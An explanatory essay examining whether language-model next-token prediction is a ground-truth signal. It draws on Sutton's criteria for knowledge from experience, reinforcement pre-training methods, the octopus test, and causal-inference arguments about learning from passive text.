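In *What's a good prediction?*, Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020) tested what happens when an agent builds on the wrong prediction. They reproduced the first two layers of Ring's scheme in a walled pen in the video game Minecraft. One agent learned the touch prediction from its touch sensor and a hundred pixels of its view. The other had a single input that never changed, so its prediction could only drift up while it was touching a wall and down when it wasn't. The second agent did better by the researchers' error measure.

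Both agents then used their touch predictions as the signal for a second layer of predictions, about what would happen if they turned left or right. Both had adequate inputs for this layer, but the second agent's predictions were badly wrong. It predicted a wall on its left even as it was turning so that the wall would be on its right. Again, the error measure barely distinguished the two agents. The researchers could see the failure only because the pen was simple enough to compare the predictions with the walls' actual positions.

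The measure estimates how close a learner has come to the best it can do with its inputs. A learner with one constant input reaches its best quickly because that best is so poor. White and colleagues used a closely related estimate for their thousand policies. Their predictions may well have been good, but a fall in this kind of error is weaker evidence of that than it looks.

This result is awkward for Sutton's Verification Principle, which requires a system to check its own knowledge, because an agent could check its predictions continually by such a measure and still keep the wrong ones. Kearney and colleagues suggest that the agent should also examine how it is learning. If an input is relevant to a prediction, the agent should end up giving it a large weight and making only small further changes to that weight. A score based on this separated the good predictions from the bad in the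 Minecraft pen, although that is a single, simple test.

### Ancient Rome, theorems and contracts

Sutton himself raises a different objection, that much of what people know does not seem to be about their sensations. On a slide, he contrasts statements such as "The Eiffel tower is in Paris" and "Most birds have wings" with "My foot is sore" and "The 7th pixel will be blue in 3 steps". He calls the difference "quite a gap".

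His reply is that an agent gets information about the world only through its sensors and affects the world only through its actions, so everything it knows about the world must be a fact about its experience. The premise is hard to deny, but the conclusion does not follow. An astronomer can get all her evidence about a star through a telescope without her beliefs being about the telescope. Philosophers in the early twentieth century tried to translate statements about the world into statements about sensation, and in 1951 W. V. Quine gave a well-known reason for thinking that this could not be done one statement at a time. Most statements predict particular sensations only in combination with other beliefs. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" predicts what I will see from the train only if I also believe that this is the train to Paris, that the fog has lifted and that my eyes are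 working.

History is especially difficult, because no action now will let anyone watch Caesar cross the Rubicon. An agent can instead predict what it would find if it opened a history book, asked a classicist or dug in the right place. Ring hopes that predictions will one day cover even ancient Rome. But for many historical facts, most of the available predictions would be about what people have written, which is Sutton's objection to the predictions of a language model. Such predictions can also come true when the historical claim is false, for instance if every surviving account copies the same mistake.

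Sutton excludes mathematics because, he says, it is true in any world and so is not knowledge about this one. Ring would like to include it. Sutton's exclusion is reasonable, but it means that the theory does not explain what a system such as AlphaProof knows when it has proved a theorem. The theory covers only the related knowledge that the proof checker will accept a certain sequence of steps.

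Legal claims seem easier to treat as predictions, but this reading has trouble with judges. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes said in 1897 that by the law he meant prophecies of what the courts will do, and "this contract is void" can be read as a prediction of what will happen if you try to enforce it. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that this doesn't explain what a judge is asking. A judge who asks whether a contract is void wants to know how she should decide, and a prediction of her own ruling would not help her.

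Sutton says that the gap is big, that computing power and human ingenuity are big too, and that researchers should be ambitious. He does not claim to have closed the gap.

### Three conditions

The theory may not cover everything people know, but it gives a fairly definite test for what an agent could learn about the world from experience.

The first condition is that the prediction concerns the agent's own stream of sensations and actions. The knowledge must be about that stream but doesn't have to be learned from it. Sutton agrees that some things may be built in and says his point is that "everything is about experience", not that everything is learned from it. He also allows that people might add knowledge by hand once an agent has the right abstractions to attach it to.

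The second condition is that the prediction depends on action, meaning that it is about what the agent would sense if it behaved in a certain way. Ring distinguishes what *could* happen, given the agent's choices, from what will happen regardless. A GVF always includes a policy, but that policy can be whatever the agent is already doing, and if the agent cannot influence the signal, as with tomorrow's rain, the choice of policy doesn't change the prediction. A prediction can therefore fit the GVF formula without meeting this condition, and even the next token of a document could be used as the signal.

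The third condition is that the agent can check the prediction itself, by acting and comparing the result with what it predicted. Sutton's robot with the chair detector meets this condition only once it can try sitting on things. The agent need not have made the comparison already, since White and colleagues' robot never carried out most of its thousand policies. But it must be able to follow the policy, or enough of it to learn from, and to sense the result. Ring adds that knowledge should be useful to the agent. The Minecraft experiment suggests that usefulness needs a separate test, because a prediction can meet all three conditions, have low error by the agent's own measure, and still cause errors in every prediction built on it.

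## Is the next token a ground-truth signal?

When Patel defended language models as making guesses and correcting them, he was describing a calculation that the training program performs for every token in the corpus. A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score. A function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The program then computes the *cross-entropy loss*, which depends only on the probability that the network gave to the recorded token:

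loss = −log p(recorded token | text so far)

If the logarithm is to base 2, the loss is measured in bits and is often called the surprise. The loss is zero if the network gave the token a probability of 1, one bit if it gave a probability of a half, and two bits if it gave a probability of a quarter.

Suppose a network is predicting the next word after "On Saturday Leeds was", and the only options are "dry", "wet" and "cold". It gives "wet" a probability of 0.5 and the others 0.25 each. The next word in the document is "dry", so the surprise is two bits.

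To reduce the loss, the program computes its *gradient*, which is how fast the loss changes as each score changes. With natural logarithms, this is the token's probability minus 1 for the recorded token, and simply the token's probability for every other. The program moves each score in the opposite direction. With a step size of 1, the result is:

| Word | Probability before | Recorded? | Change in score | Probability after |
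|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 0.250 | yes | +0.75 | 0.515 |
| wet | 0.500 | no | −0.50 | 0.295 |
| cold | 0.250 | no | −0.25 | 0.190 |

The loss on the same sentence would now be 0.96 bits. Real training takes much smaller steps and changes the weights that produce the scores, so the correction also affects the network's predictions for other sentences.

### Why honest probabilities win

Suppose that in a large collection of documents, "On Saturday Leeds was" continues with "dry" 60% of the time, "wet" 30% and "cold" 10%. A network that gives exactly those probabilities has an average surprise of 1.30 bits. If it gives each word a third, the average is 1.58 bits. If it overconfidently gives "dry" 90% and the others 5% each, the average is 1.82 bits, because the surprise is large whenever the next word is "wet" or "cold".

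No other set of probabilities does better than the true frequencies. If q stands for the true frequencies and p for the network's probabilities,

average loss = H(q) + D(q‖p)

H(q) is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no predictor can remove. D(q‖p) measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only when they match. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*. Many natural ways of scoring a guess lack this property. If the network earned a point for each correct guess, it would do best by always predicting "dry", and keeping track of how often the answer is "wet" would not improve its score.

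Next-token training rewards a model for matching its corpus. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) states that, for a network that could represent any function, the loss is lowest when the probability of a token equals the number of times it follows the text so far in the training data, divided by the number of times that text appears. If 60 out of 100 documents say that Leeds was dry, the probability that minimizes the loss is 0.6, even if all 60 were copied from one mistaken report.

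Counting doesn't help with most passages, because all but the shortest usually appear only once. The network has to rely on what it learned from other passages, and it can fail. Engineers measure how badly it fails by computing the loss on documents that they kept out of training. So Sutton's charge that a language model has no notion of being wrong does not hold for pretraining. The network can be wrong about text it has never seen, by a measurable number of bits, without anyone judging its answer. This doesn't settle whether a network that gives good probabilities for words also gives good probabilities for facts.

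### Is imitation one-step reinforcement learning?

In his follow-up to the interview, Patel made the stronger claim that imitation learning is just reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, in which the network receives a reward in proportion to how well it predicted the true token.

One can check this by comparing the two gradients. A common way to do reinforcement learning is to let the agent try an action and then make that action more probable in proportion to the reward. If π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, the average change for a one-step episode follows

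average over actions of [ reward(a) × ∇ log π(a) ]

where ∇ log π(a) is the change to the weights that most quickly makes the action more probable. For the cross-entropy loss, the change follows

∇ log π(recorded token)

with no averaging, since the document supplies the token. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, show that the two expressions are equal if the reward is 1/π for the recorded token and 0 for every other token.

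In the Leeds example, a network that sampled its guesses from its own probabilities would output "dry" a quarter of the time. If each "dry" guess received a reward of 4, the average weight change would be 4 × ¼ × ∇ log π("dry") = ∇ log π("dry"), the same as with cross-entropy.

Patel's claim is therefore correct in a precise sense, but the reward is unusual. It is higher when the network gave the token a lower probability, and it shrinks as the network improves. An ordinary reward of 1 for a correct guess would change the weights only a quarter as much here, and a thousandth as much for a token with a probability of 1 in 1,000. It would also train the network toward a different result, because always answering "dry" is the best strategy under that rule. One could stay closer to Patel's wording by treating the whole list of probabilities as the action and minus the surprise as its reward.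 But once the token is known, a formula gives the reward for every list the network could have produced, so trying different lists would reveal nothing new.

Wu and colleagues used this equivalence to train networks of up to 20 billion weights with altered rewards, some of which made the network concentrate its probability on fewer tokens. On mathematics problems, these more concentrated networks did better in later reinforcement learning, even though more varied guesses might have given a network more to explore. This supports Patel's view that pretraining provides a starting point for later learning, and suggests that engineers can shape that starting point. However, the altered rewards are generally not proper scoring rules, so part of the improvement came from no longer training the network to match the true probabilities of the next token.

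The equivalence covers a single update. The situations in which the two kinds of learner make their updates differ in three ways.

The document supplies the right answer, which is why the score for "dry" rose in the table above even though the network had scored "wet" highest. A reinforcement learner that tried "wet" and received no reward would learn that "wet" was wrong, but not which of the other words was right. With a real vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand tokens, being given the right answer makes learning far faster. Sutton objects to this kind of signal. He told Patel that an agent's normal life never supplies data on what it should have done.

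The network doesn't explore, either. Engineers train it with *teacher forcing*, in which it always continues from the recorded text, even where it would have written something else. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) calls such a corpus *passive data* and contrasts it with data that a model gathers through its own interactions. A network that does badly on chess puzzles gets another one only if the corpus contains it.

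Finally, as Sutton complains, the prediction never changes what comes next. Much of reinforcement learning deals with actions whose effects appear later, such as a chess sacrifice that brings an advantage twenty moves later, but an episode one token long has no later steps for the prediction to affect.

### Next-token prediction as a general value function

Sutton's general value functions can express next-token prediction. Let the signal be 1 if the next token is "dry" and 0 otherwise, set the continuation factor to 0 so that the sum ends after one step, and let the state be the text so far. The value is then

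v(s) = E[C₁] = the probability that the next token is "dry"

The temporal-difference error also becomes very simple. With a continuation factor of 0, the prediction at the next state drops out, leaving

δ = C₁ − V(s)

For the three words in the example, δ is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for "dry", 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for "wet" and 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 for "cold". The cross-entropy loss produced the same changes in score. In this respect, a language model with a vocabulary of a hundred thousand tokens is like Sutton's Horde robot with a hundred thousand demons, each predicting something about the next instant.

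The short time span matters less than it might seem, because one-step predictions imply predictions about passages of any length. The probability of a whole sentence is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Errors can build up, though, when a network continues from its own output. And unlike the robot, which learned how many steps away the wall was, the network can't learn about a distant event directly.

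The formula still needs a policy, but the network takes no actions during pretraining, so any policy gives the same value. Next-token prediction therefore fails one of the three conditions for knowledge gained from experience, which is that the prediction must depend on action.

The next token meets the condition that predictions be about the agent's own stream only if a corpus counts as such a stream. The network receives only tokens during pretraining, so it has no other sensations to predict. Sutton, though, wants a stream that continues throughout the agent's life, and the corpus stops when training does. But users' messages are tokens too, and a network can assign probabilities to the words of a reply before it reads them. Next-token prediction would let developers compute the surprise and update the weights just as they did in pretraining, so if they don't, it is because of how they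 chose to run the system.

The remaining condition is that the agent can check its prediction by acting and comparing. Next-token prediction includes the comparison and makes it without a human judge, which the Cyc database could not do. But the network can't act to set up a test. White and colleagues' robot could answer a question about turning clockwise by turning clockwise, whereas a network's uncertain prediction about the weather in Leeds gets checked again only if the corpus mentions that weather again.

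### Writers' choices, match scores and program output

Sutton replies that the next token is what the system should say. That clearly applies to a finished chatbot, and it may also apply to the recorded tokens of a corpus, depending on where they came from.

Many tokens are writers' choices. A novelist decides that her heroine's coat is green, and a columnist chooses "disaster" over "setback". Sutton's description fits these tokens well, since the only fact for the network to learn is what a person would write. But what people say is also part of what happens in the world. A salesman who can tell how a customer will answer has made a useful prediction about an event, even though the event consists of words.

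Other tokens report outcomes. A journalist chooses whether to mention that Leeds won 3–1, but the match determines the figures. The network "should say" whatever an accurate reporter would say at this point, which depends on who scored. As long as the report is accurate, predicting what the person wrote is the same as predicting what happened.

How much knowledge of football the network needs to predict a score depends on the preceding text. If the headline has already given the score, the network only has to copy it. If the article has given only the teams' recent results, the network has to forecast the score. Similarly, the network may be able to copy an experiment's result from a paper's abstract when predicting the results section. Reporters and scientists also choose which outcomes to write up, so a network that matched the corpus perfectly would assign too high a probability to plane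 crashes and too low a probability to failed experiments.

Some tokens in corpora come from machines, in server logs, tables of instrument readings and records of programming sessions. When a programmer types `print(17 * 23)`, the computer calculates the next line, 391. In a weather station's log, the recorded token is the observed outcome. Sutton's claim that language models learn what a person would say is false of these tokens. The programming session even has the form he asks for, an action followed by its result. But the programmer performed the action, and the network can't enter a different calculation to see what happens.

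His reply therefore accurately describes how people use language models and some of the training data, but it is wrong about the rest. Tokens of the last two sorts weaken his charge that the network predicts the wrong thing, but not his charge that it does not act. The loss treats all these tokens alike, so two bits of surprise about a green coat count as much as two bits about a match score, and a column of invented readings counts as much as a real one. If the network learns to treat some texts as better guides to events than others, it must do so because this helps it predict text.

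### Can prediction be harder than writing?

Some of these tokens record things that their writers could not have predicted. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) generalized this into an argument about GPTs, OpenAI's family of language models. He thought that predicting all the text on the internet would take more intelligence than the cleverest person who wrote any of it had.

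His simplest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. A writer can produce the line "221, 13, 17" by choosing 13 and 17 and multiplying them. A network that has read only "221" must find the factors to predict the rest. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply the primes easily, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product.

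The other examples in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* are less artificial. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, and a news story reports events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. A writer may spend hours on a passage that the network has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Predicting a person's particular mistake also takes more understanding than making it. An actress who knew someone well enough to reproduce their errors on stage would not be prone to those errors herself. Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is harder than being a human. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* later used the same argument against the idea that the abilities of human authors limit what a language model can learn.

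Predicting a text can be harder than writing it, as when a product is listed before its prime factors. If the factors came first, as in "13, 17, 221", the network would only need to multiply. The example shows which predictions lower the loss, but not whether a network will learn to make them. A network that can't factor a large number gets its lowest loss by assigning each candidate a probability that matches how likely it is, and it can remain in that state however long training continues.

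Learning to factor these products may also reduce a network's total prediction loss very little. If the network could only narrow the first factor to one of the 8,363 five-digit primes, its loss on that factor would be about 13 bits. Learning to factor would save at most those 13 bits per line, or 130,000 bits if the corpus contained ten thousand such lines. The loss on the rest of a modern corpus totals trillions of bits, much of it easier to reduce. Predicting news and scientific results better would save far more, because they are common and the same knowledge of how the world works helps predict many of them.

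Readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* raised other objections. One reviewer pointed out that the post's title is about what GPTs *are*, while its argument is about the task they are trained on, and a network trained to predict need not be a predictor in any deeper sense. Another accepted the conclusion but thought the comparison with "being a human" made no sense, since people also face tasks they can't do perfectly. A defender replied that the argument requires only that improving past the human level still lowers the loss. A commenter preferred the word "simulator", used by the pseudonymous writer janus, for what results when a trained network repeatedly samples from its own predictions.

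The modest claim is correct, and it refutes the view that a system trained on human text cannot in principle exceed human ability. It is a weaker objection to Sutton's argument. It shows that what a person would say can depend on factorisation, chemistry or the result of an election. But one of Yudkowsky's own examples is a mind that knows someone so well that it gives a 20% chance to the next nonsense word they invent. Predicting that word so well would take extraordinary skill, but the mind would still be predicting only what a person would say.

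### Reinforcement Pre-Training

If next-token prediction resembles one-step reinforcement learning, engineers could turn it into actual reinforcement learning by letting the network reason before it predicts. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this at Microsoft in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*. Their network reads part of a document, writes out its reasoning about what comes next, and then makes a prediction. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the recorded text and 0 otherwise. The network makes eight attempts at each position, and training makes the successful attempts more likely, including their reasoning.

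"Reinforcement Pre-Training" started with a 14-billion-weight network that could already reason and trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions, using a smaller network to skip the easy tokens. On the hardest tokens in a held-out set, the trained network was right 23.75% of the time. The original network was right 20.43% of the time when it predicted directly, and only 1.41% of the time when it had to reason first. The 1.41% probably reflects an unfamiliar task as much as poor reasoning, because clearer instructions raised similar scores considerably. The fairer comparison is therefore with 20.43%.

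The training also helped with other tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the score rose from 68.9% to 71.1%. After further training on problems with checkable answers, the network scored 58.3% on a separate test, compared with 52.7% for the original network given the same further training. A version that had instead continued with ordinary next-token prediction scored 13.0%. That low score mostly shows that a network trained to reason can stop reasoning if engineers go back to training it on plain text. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested one size of network on mathematical text and did not start from an ordinary pretrained network.

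Their all-or-nothing reward is also the point-per-guess rule again, so it favours the most likely token over honest probabilities. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, a method from NVIDIA, avoid this by rewarding a thought according to how much it improves the prediction:

reward = log p(recorded token | text, thought) − log p(recorded token | text)

The second probability comes from a slowly updated copy of the network that predicts without first generating a thought. A thought that raises the probability of "dry" from 0.25 to 0.5 receives a reward of one bit, and a misleading thought receives a negative reward. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that for any given thought, the average reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy, so the method directly extends ordinary pretraining.

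The method raised a 1.7-billion-weight network's average score on a set of mathematics and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary pretraining on the same tokens raised it to 30.9%. After both versions received identical further training, the gap narrowed to 42.5% against 39.9%. The method also raised a 12-billion-weight network's average from 42.8% to 61.3%. Further training removed some of that advantage, and on one average of science scores the network trained without the method did better, at 66.9% against 64.8%.

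Other successors change the unit of prediction. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues at Tencent, 2025) has the network predict the next sentence, and a second model checks whether the prediction means the same as the recorded sentence. After this training, a 4-billion-weight network scored 8.1 percentage points higher on a test of graduate-level science questions and 6.6 points higher on a mathematics competition. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) gives partial credit based on how similar the network's internal activity is for its own continuation and for the recorded one. *LoopRPT* (2026) adapts Microsoft's method to networks that refine their internal state several times before each prediction.

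Dong and colleagues call their reward verifiable because a program can check it. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) calls such rewards pseudo-rewards because ordinary text has many valid continuations and no objective check. Both descriptions are fair. A program can confirm that the next word in the document is "dry", but a writer could equally well have written that Leeds was "quiet" on Saturday. A mathematics problem with one answer doesn't allow such alternatives.

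These methods let the network explore and give its actions consequences, both of which matter to Sutton's argument. The network tries different thoughts and learns which ones help, but its actions affect only its own prediction, not the document. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) notes that in all the early versions, the reward still comes from the likelihood or correctness of recorded text. The ground truth is therefore the same as before, even though the algorithm is now reinforcement learning.

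In one example of the reasoning that Dong and colleagues print, the network has to continue a lesson on vectors after the words "go over some". Its reasoning lists "examples", "steps" and "methods" as candidates, and takes into account how textbooks usually proceed and how the page is laid out. All of this concerns what the writer is likely to put next. In another example, the network works through a comparison of fractions to find the next number, so the answer depends on the arithmetic as well as on the author's habits.

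In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) go further and replace the ground truth with a model's judgement. A network writes the next 128 tokens of a document, and an already trained model judges them for quality, safety and factual accuracy. The researchers argue that matching the recorded text is not always desirable, because it may be false or unsafe. Their method produced relative improvements over ordinary pretraining of 36.2% in factuality scores and 18.5% in safety scores. The judge can rate a better continuation above the one in the document, which no version of next-token prediction allows. But its verdict is still what Silver and Sutton call prejudgement, made by a machine instead of a human rater. To check facts, the judge compares the network's text with the human continuation, which it is instructed to assume is accurate.

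## What can a learner find out about the world from text without acting in it?

In a 2023 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that predicting text well requires knowledge of more than text. Predicting the next token well, he said, means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". People's thoughts, feelings and ideas shape what they write, so a good enough predictor could infer them from the writing. He thought such a predictor could even extrapolate, within limits, to what someone wiser than any of its sources would do.

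In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) claim that a system trained only to predict text cannot, even in principle, learn what the text means. They define *form* as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and *meaning* as the relation between a form and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.

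### The octopus test

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and type messages to each other through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus who can't see either island, taps the cable. He knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time he can predict B's replies accurately. Then he cuts the cable and starts answering A as if he were B.

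As long as A sends small talk, O may well fool her. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks what he thinks. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so he couldn't build the catapult. But B used to answer messages with similar wording by saying "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A is satisfied because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help in making a weapon. O has nothing useful to say, and he would fail the test if A survived long enough to notice the deception.

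Bender and Koller put A's question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" A chatbot in 2026 would give A much better advice. This casts some doubt on their claim that the amount of text is irrelevant, though it doesn't refute their argument about O, who had overheard only two people, while a modern corpus includes survival guides. Bender and Koller argue that people keep finding new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that he can't generalise. If he had read thousands of descriptions of sharp, stiff and heavy things, he might work out what to do with a stick without having met this request before. We need experiments, including ones that look inside networks, to find out whether they generalise like this.

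Their argument about reference is stronger. O couldn't pick a coconut out of a row of objects, however much he had read about coconuts, because nothing sent over the cable connects the word to how a coconut looks. But he could still know something about coconuts, just as people know about many things they have never perceived.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "meaning". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) relates the disagreement to the distinction between *linguistic meaning*, which an expression keeps across contexts, and *speaker meaning*, which is what someone intends on a particular occasion. Bender and Koller make much the same distinction and think that neither can be learned from form alone. Their case seems weaker for linguistic meaning, because an expression's linguistic meaning shows up in thousands of uses, while a speaker's intention may show up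 in only one message. In the philosophy section of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and colleagues found no decisive reason to think that future models could, or could not, come to understand language.

Bender and Koller also propose a test in which someone trains a network on all the Java programs on GitHub, without showing it their outputs, and then asks it to execute one. They say the request is ridiculous because the training data contains nothing about what running a program does. Colleagues pointed out that real code includes tests, which specify what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept this, but say that such tests are partial *grounding*, which goes beyond form, and that developers would have to equip the network to recognise them.

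That concession weakens their argument considerably. If tests and recorded outputs count as form, a network can learn something about what programs do from form. If they don't count, then the corpora developers use contain more than form, and the argument doesn't apply to them. A network also may not need special equipment to learn from tests. After `x = 3`, a network that predicts what follows `assert x ==` gets a lower loss by giving "3" a high probability.

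### A hidden number

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied how much a learner could find out by asking whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner could ask about any two expressions in any context, and it always got a correct answer. A corpus provides less information, because it contains answers only to the questions its writers happened to address. The learner then had to represent each expression so that the representations could be used to determine, without further questions, whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context.

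A learner can tell which expressions are equal if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in simple arithmetic. To represent "2+6", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and asks whether each one equals "2+6". The first match is "8", and the learner stores its position. The same search for "5+3" also stops at "8", so the learner can tell that the two sums are equal.

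Learning meaning from text can fail when the values of expressions depend on context. Merrill and colleagues describe a set of languages in which a program checks whether a visible number, n, is less than a hidden number, M. The hidden number is fixed within each language but differs between them, and in one language it is infinite. The learner must determine whether "n is less than M" always has the same value as "True". It might ask about n = 10, n = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000 and get a yes each time, but M could still be either infinite or 1,000,001. However many questions it asks, some finite M fits all the answers.

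The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that acting would help. An agent that could run these programs would also see only a finite number of results, and any finite set of results fits more than one rule, so it couldn't identify the right one either unless it could look up M. The difficulty also disappears if n has an upper limit. Merrill and colleagues note that the learner could then find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about twenty questions if n goes up to a million. Their standard allows no mistakes, and they say they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they think a similar result is likely.

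### Seeing and doing

Another objection to Sutskever concerns facts more than meaning. New Savanna's blog post *How far can next-token prediction take us?* (2024) argues that he confuses the world with people's ideas of it. Text reflects those ideas, so a network that predicts text will at best approximate how people think. This is too strong as stated, because people's ideas depend partly on the world, and a learner can still find out about the world from text that reflects them. But even a perfectly accurate record can leave out one kind of fact.

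Suppose a county has 1,000 potato fields, half on damp soil and half on dry. Blight, a fungal disease, is worse on damp soil, so farmers there are more likely to spray. At harvest, the fields look like this:

| Soil | Sprayed fields | Healthy | Unsprayed fields | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damp | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Dry | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

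A sprayed field is less likely to be healthy than an unsprayed one, by 58% to 70%. Yet spraying helps on both kinds of soil. If farmers sprayed every field, the share of healthy fields would be

½ × 50% + ½ × 90% = 70%

and if they sprayed none, it would be

½ × 30% + ½ × 80% = 55%

Causal inference, the study of how to learn about causes from data, has a different notation for each quantity. P(healthy | sprayed) = 58% is the chance that a field is healthy if you *see* that someone has sprayed it. P(healthy | do(sprayed)) = 70% is the chance that it is healthy if you spray it regardless of its soil. The numbers differ because damp soil is a *confounder*, meaning that it affects both the spraying and the blight.

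Now suppose the records leave out the soil. The figures are 58% and 70%, and they would be the same if soil made no difference and the spray damaged the plants. A network could predict these records as well as possible without favouring the true explanation over the false one. So Sutskever's claim doesn't hold in general, because two different realities can produce the same text. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued on similar grounds that a system that only fits observed data can learn associations but can't reason about actions.

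### Experiments in print

Most corpora contain more than harvest records, though. They may include a report by an agronomist who tossed a coin for each of 1,000 fields, sprayed the fields that got heads, and found that 70% of the sprayed fields stayed healthy, compared with 55% of the others. Coin tosses don't depend on the soil, so the difference between these percentages measures the effect of spraying. A network that learns to predict the percentages has learned the result of an action without taking it.

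*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about text in general. Data from an experiment are still experimental when a person or a network reads them in a scientific paper. Text also records programmers changing a line of code to see if that fixes a bug, and it includes explanations of why one thing led to another. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such explanations could supply the reference to the outside world that Pearl found missing.

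A network still has to distinguish the agronomist's figures from the county's, and the training target doesn't help, because in both documents the correct answer is whatever token comes next. Words such as "randomised" do help, and a network that keeps track of how a study was done will predict its results better. Some critics reply that such a network only repeats causal facts that people have already discovered. Lampinen and colleagues therefore tested whether a network could learn from recordings how to discover new causal facts.

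### Learning to experiment by imitation

Their simplest environment has five variables, A to E, some of which affect others. The connections change in every episode. The agent first gets five steps, enough to set each variable once to a high or low value and see what else changes. It then has to make a particular variable as large as possible.

The agent learned only by predicting the actions of an expert in recorded episodes. The expert set each variable in turn, worked out the connections and chose the best action. The recordings covered 1,277 different arrangements of the variables, and D never affected E in any of them, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then let the agent act in episodes where D had the strongest influence on E. It set the variables, found the new connection and used it, earning close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy much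 better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value or relying on correlations.

The agent had to be able to experiment during the test. Without experiments in either training or testing, it did much worse. Letting it watch the variables change by themselves helped, but it still did far worse than when it could experiment. It also needed varied recordings. With 428 arrangements it generalised less well, and with 195 it did poorly.

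The first phase is easy to copy because it is a fixed routine of setting each variable in turn. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue showed which five mattered, and the expert experimented only on those. The agent learned to do the same for combinations of five that never appeared in the recordings.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only on next-token prediction. In a text game, the reward depended on an object's colour, shape or texture, and Chinchilla wasn't told which. In each trial, it could change a feature of one of three identical objects and see whether choosing that object earned the reward. After three trials, it had to choose from a new set of objects. Its input included four worked examples, in which the feature that determined the reward was always one of the same two. Chinchilla could still find the right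 feature in new games where it was the third one, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

The result was sensitive to the choice of examples. The researchers tried ten sets and kept the one that worked best on games with the two familiar features. In a variant, the expert in the examples stopped experimenting once it had found the answer. When the missing feature was texture, which the expert tried last, Chinchilla's performance fell drastically. None of those examples showed more than one failed experiment, or any test of texture.

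These results come from tiny worlds with a handful of possible experiments, and Lampinen and colleagues say that active learning can be much more efficient than passive learning. Still, the agents did more than recite the recordings. They discovered that D affected E, which the recordings didn't contain, using a method they had learned without acting.

### Taking your own guess as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a game to show that imitation can also go badly wrong. One of two boxes, chosen at random with equal odds, contains a prize, and the other contains a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A network learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

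In the recordings, opening box 1 always leads to a prize, and so does opening box 2. The network therefore learns that

P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1

This is correct for predicting the expert, whose choice reveals where the prize is. Now the network plays. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it will be certain of a prize, though the true probability is

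P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½

Ortega and colleagues call this a *delusion*. The fact the expert knew is the confounder, like the soil in the potato fields, because it affects both the choice of box and the result.

You might expect the network to correct itself as soon as it found a frog. With less obvious feedback, it may not. Ortega and colleagues also describe a game with five levers, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the network happens to pull lever 3 and gets nothing. An expert would be six times as likely to pull lever 3 if it were the best lever as if another one were. Getting nothing is only a third as likely if lever 3 is the best (25% against 75%). Multiplying the two gives

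6 × ⅓ = 2

so the network should now consider lever 3 twice as likely as before, relative to any other lever, even though the pull failed. If it ignored the fact that it had chosen lever 3, the failure alone would cut those odds to a third. In three simulated games of twenty pulls, the version that counted its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong lever twice. The version that ignored them moved towards the best lever in all three.

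Language models face the same problem because their own output becomes part of the text they continue. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it to tacos and the assistant agrees, but when the customer asks again, it says cheeseburgers. In a human document, the statement about cheeseburgers would be good evidence because the writer has probably seen the menu, but it is no evidence when the model generated it from a guess. Adding the model's output to the next training corpus makes the problem worse, because the next model will learn these guesses as if people had written them.

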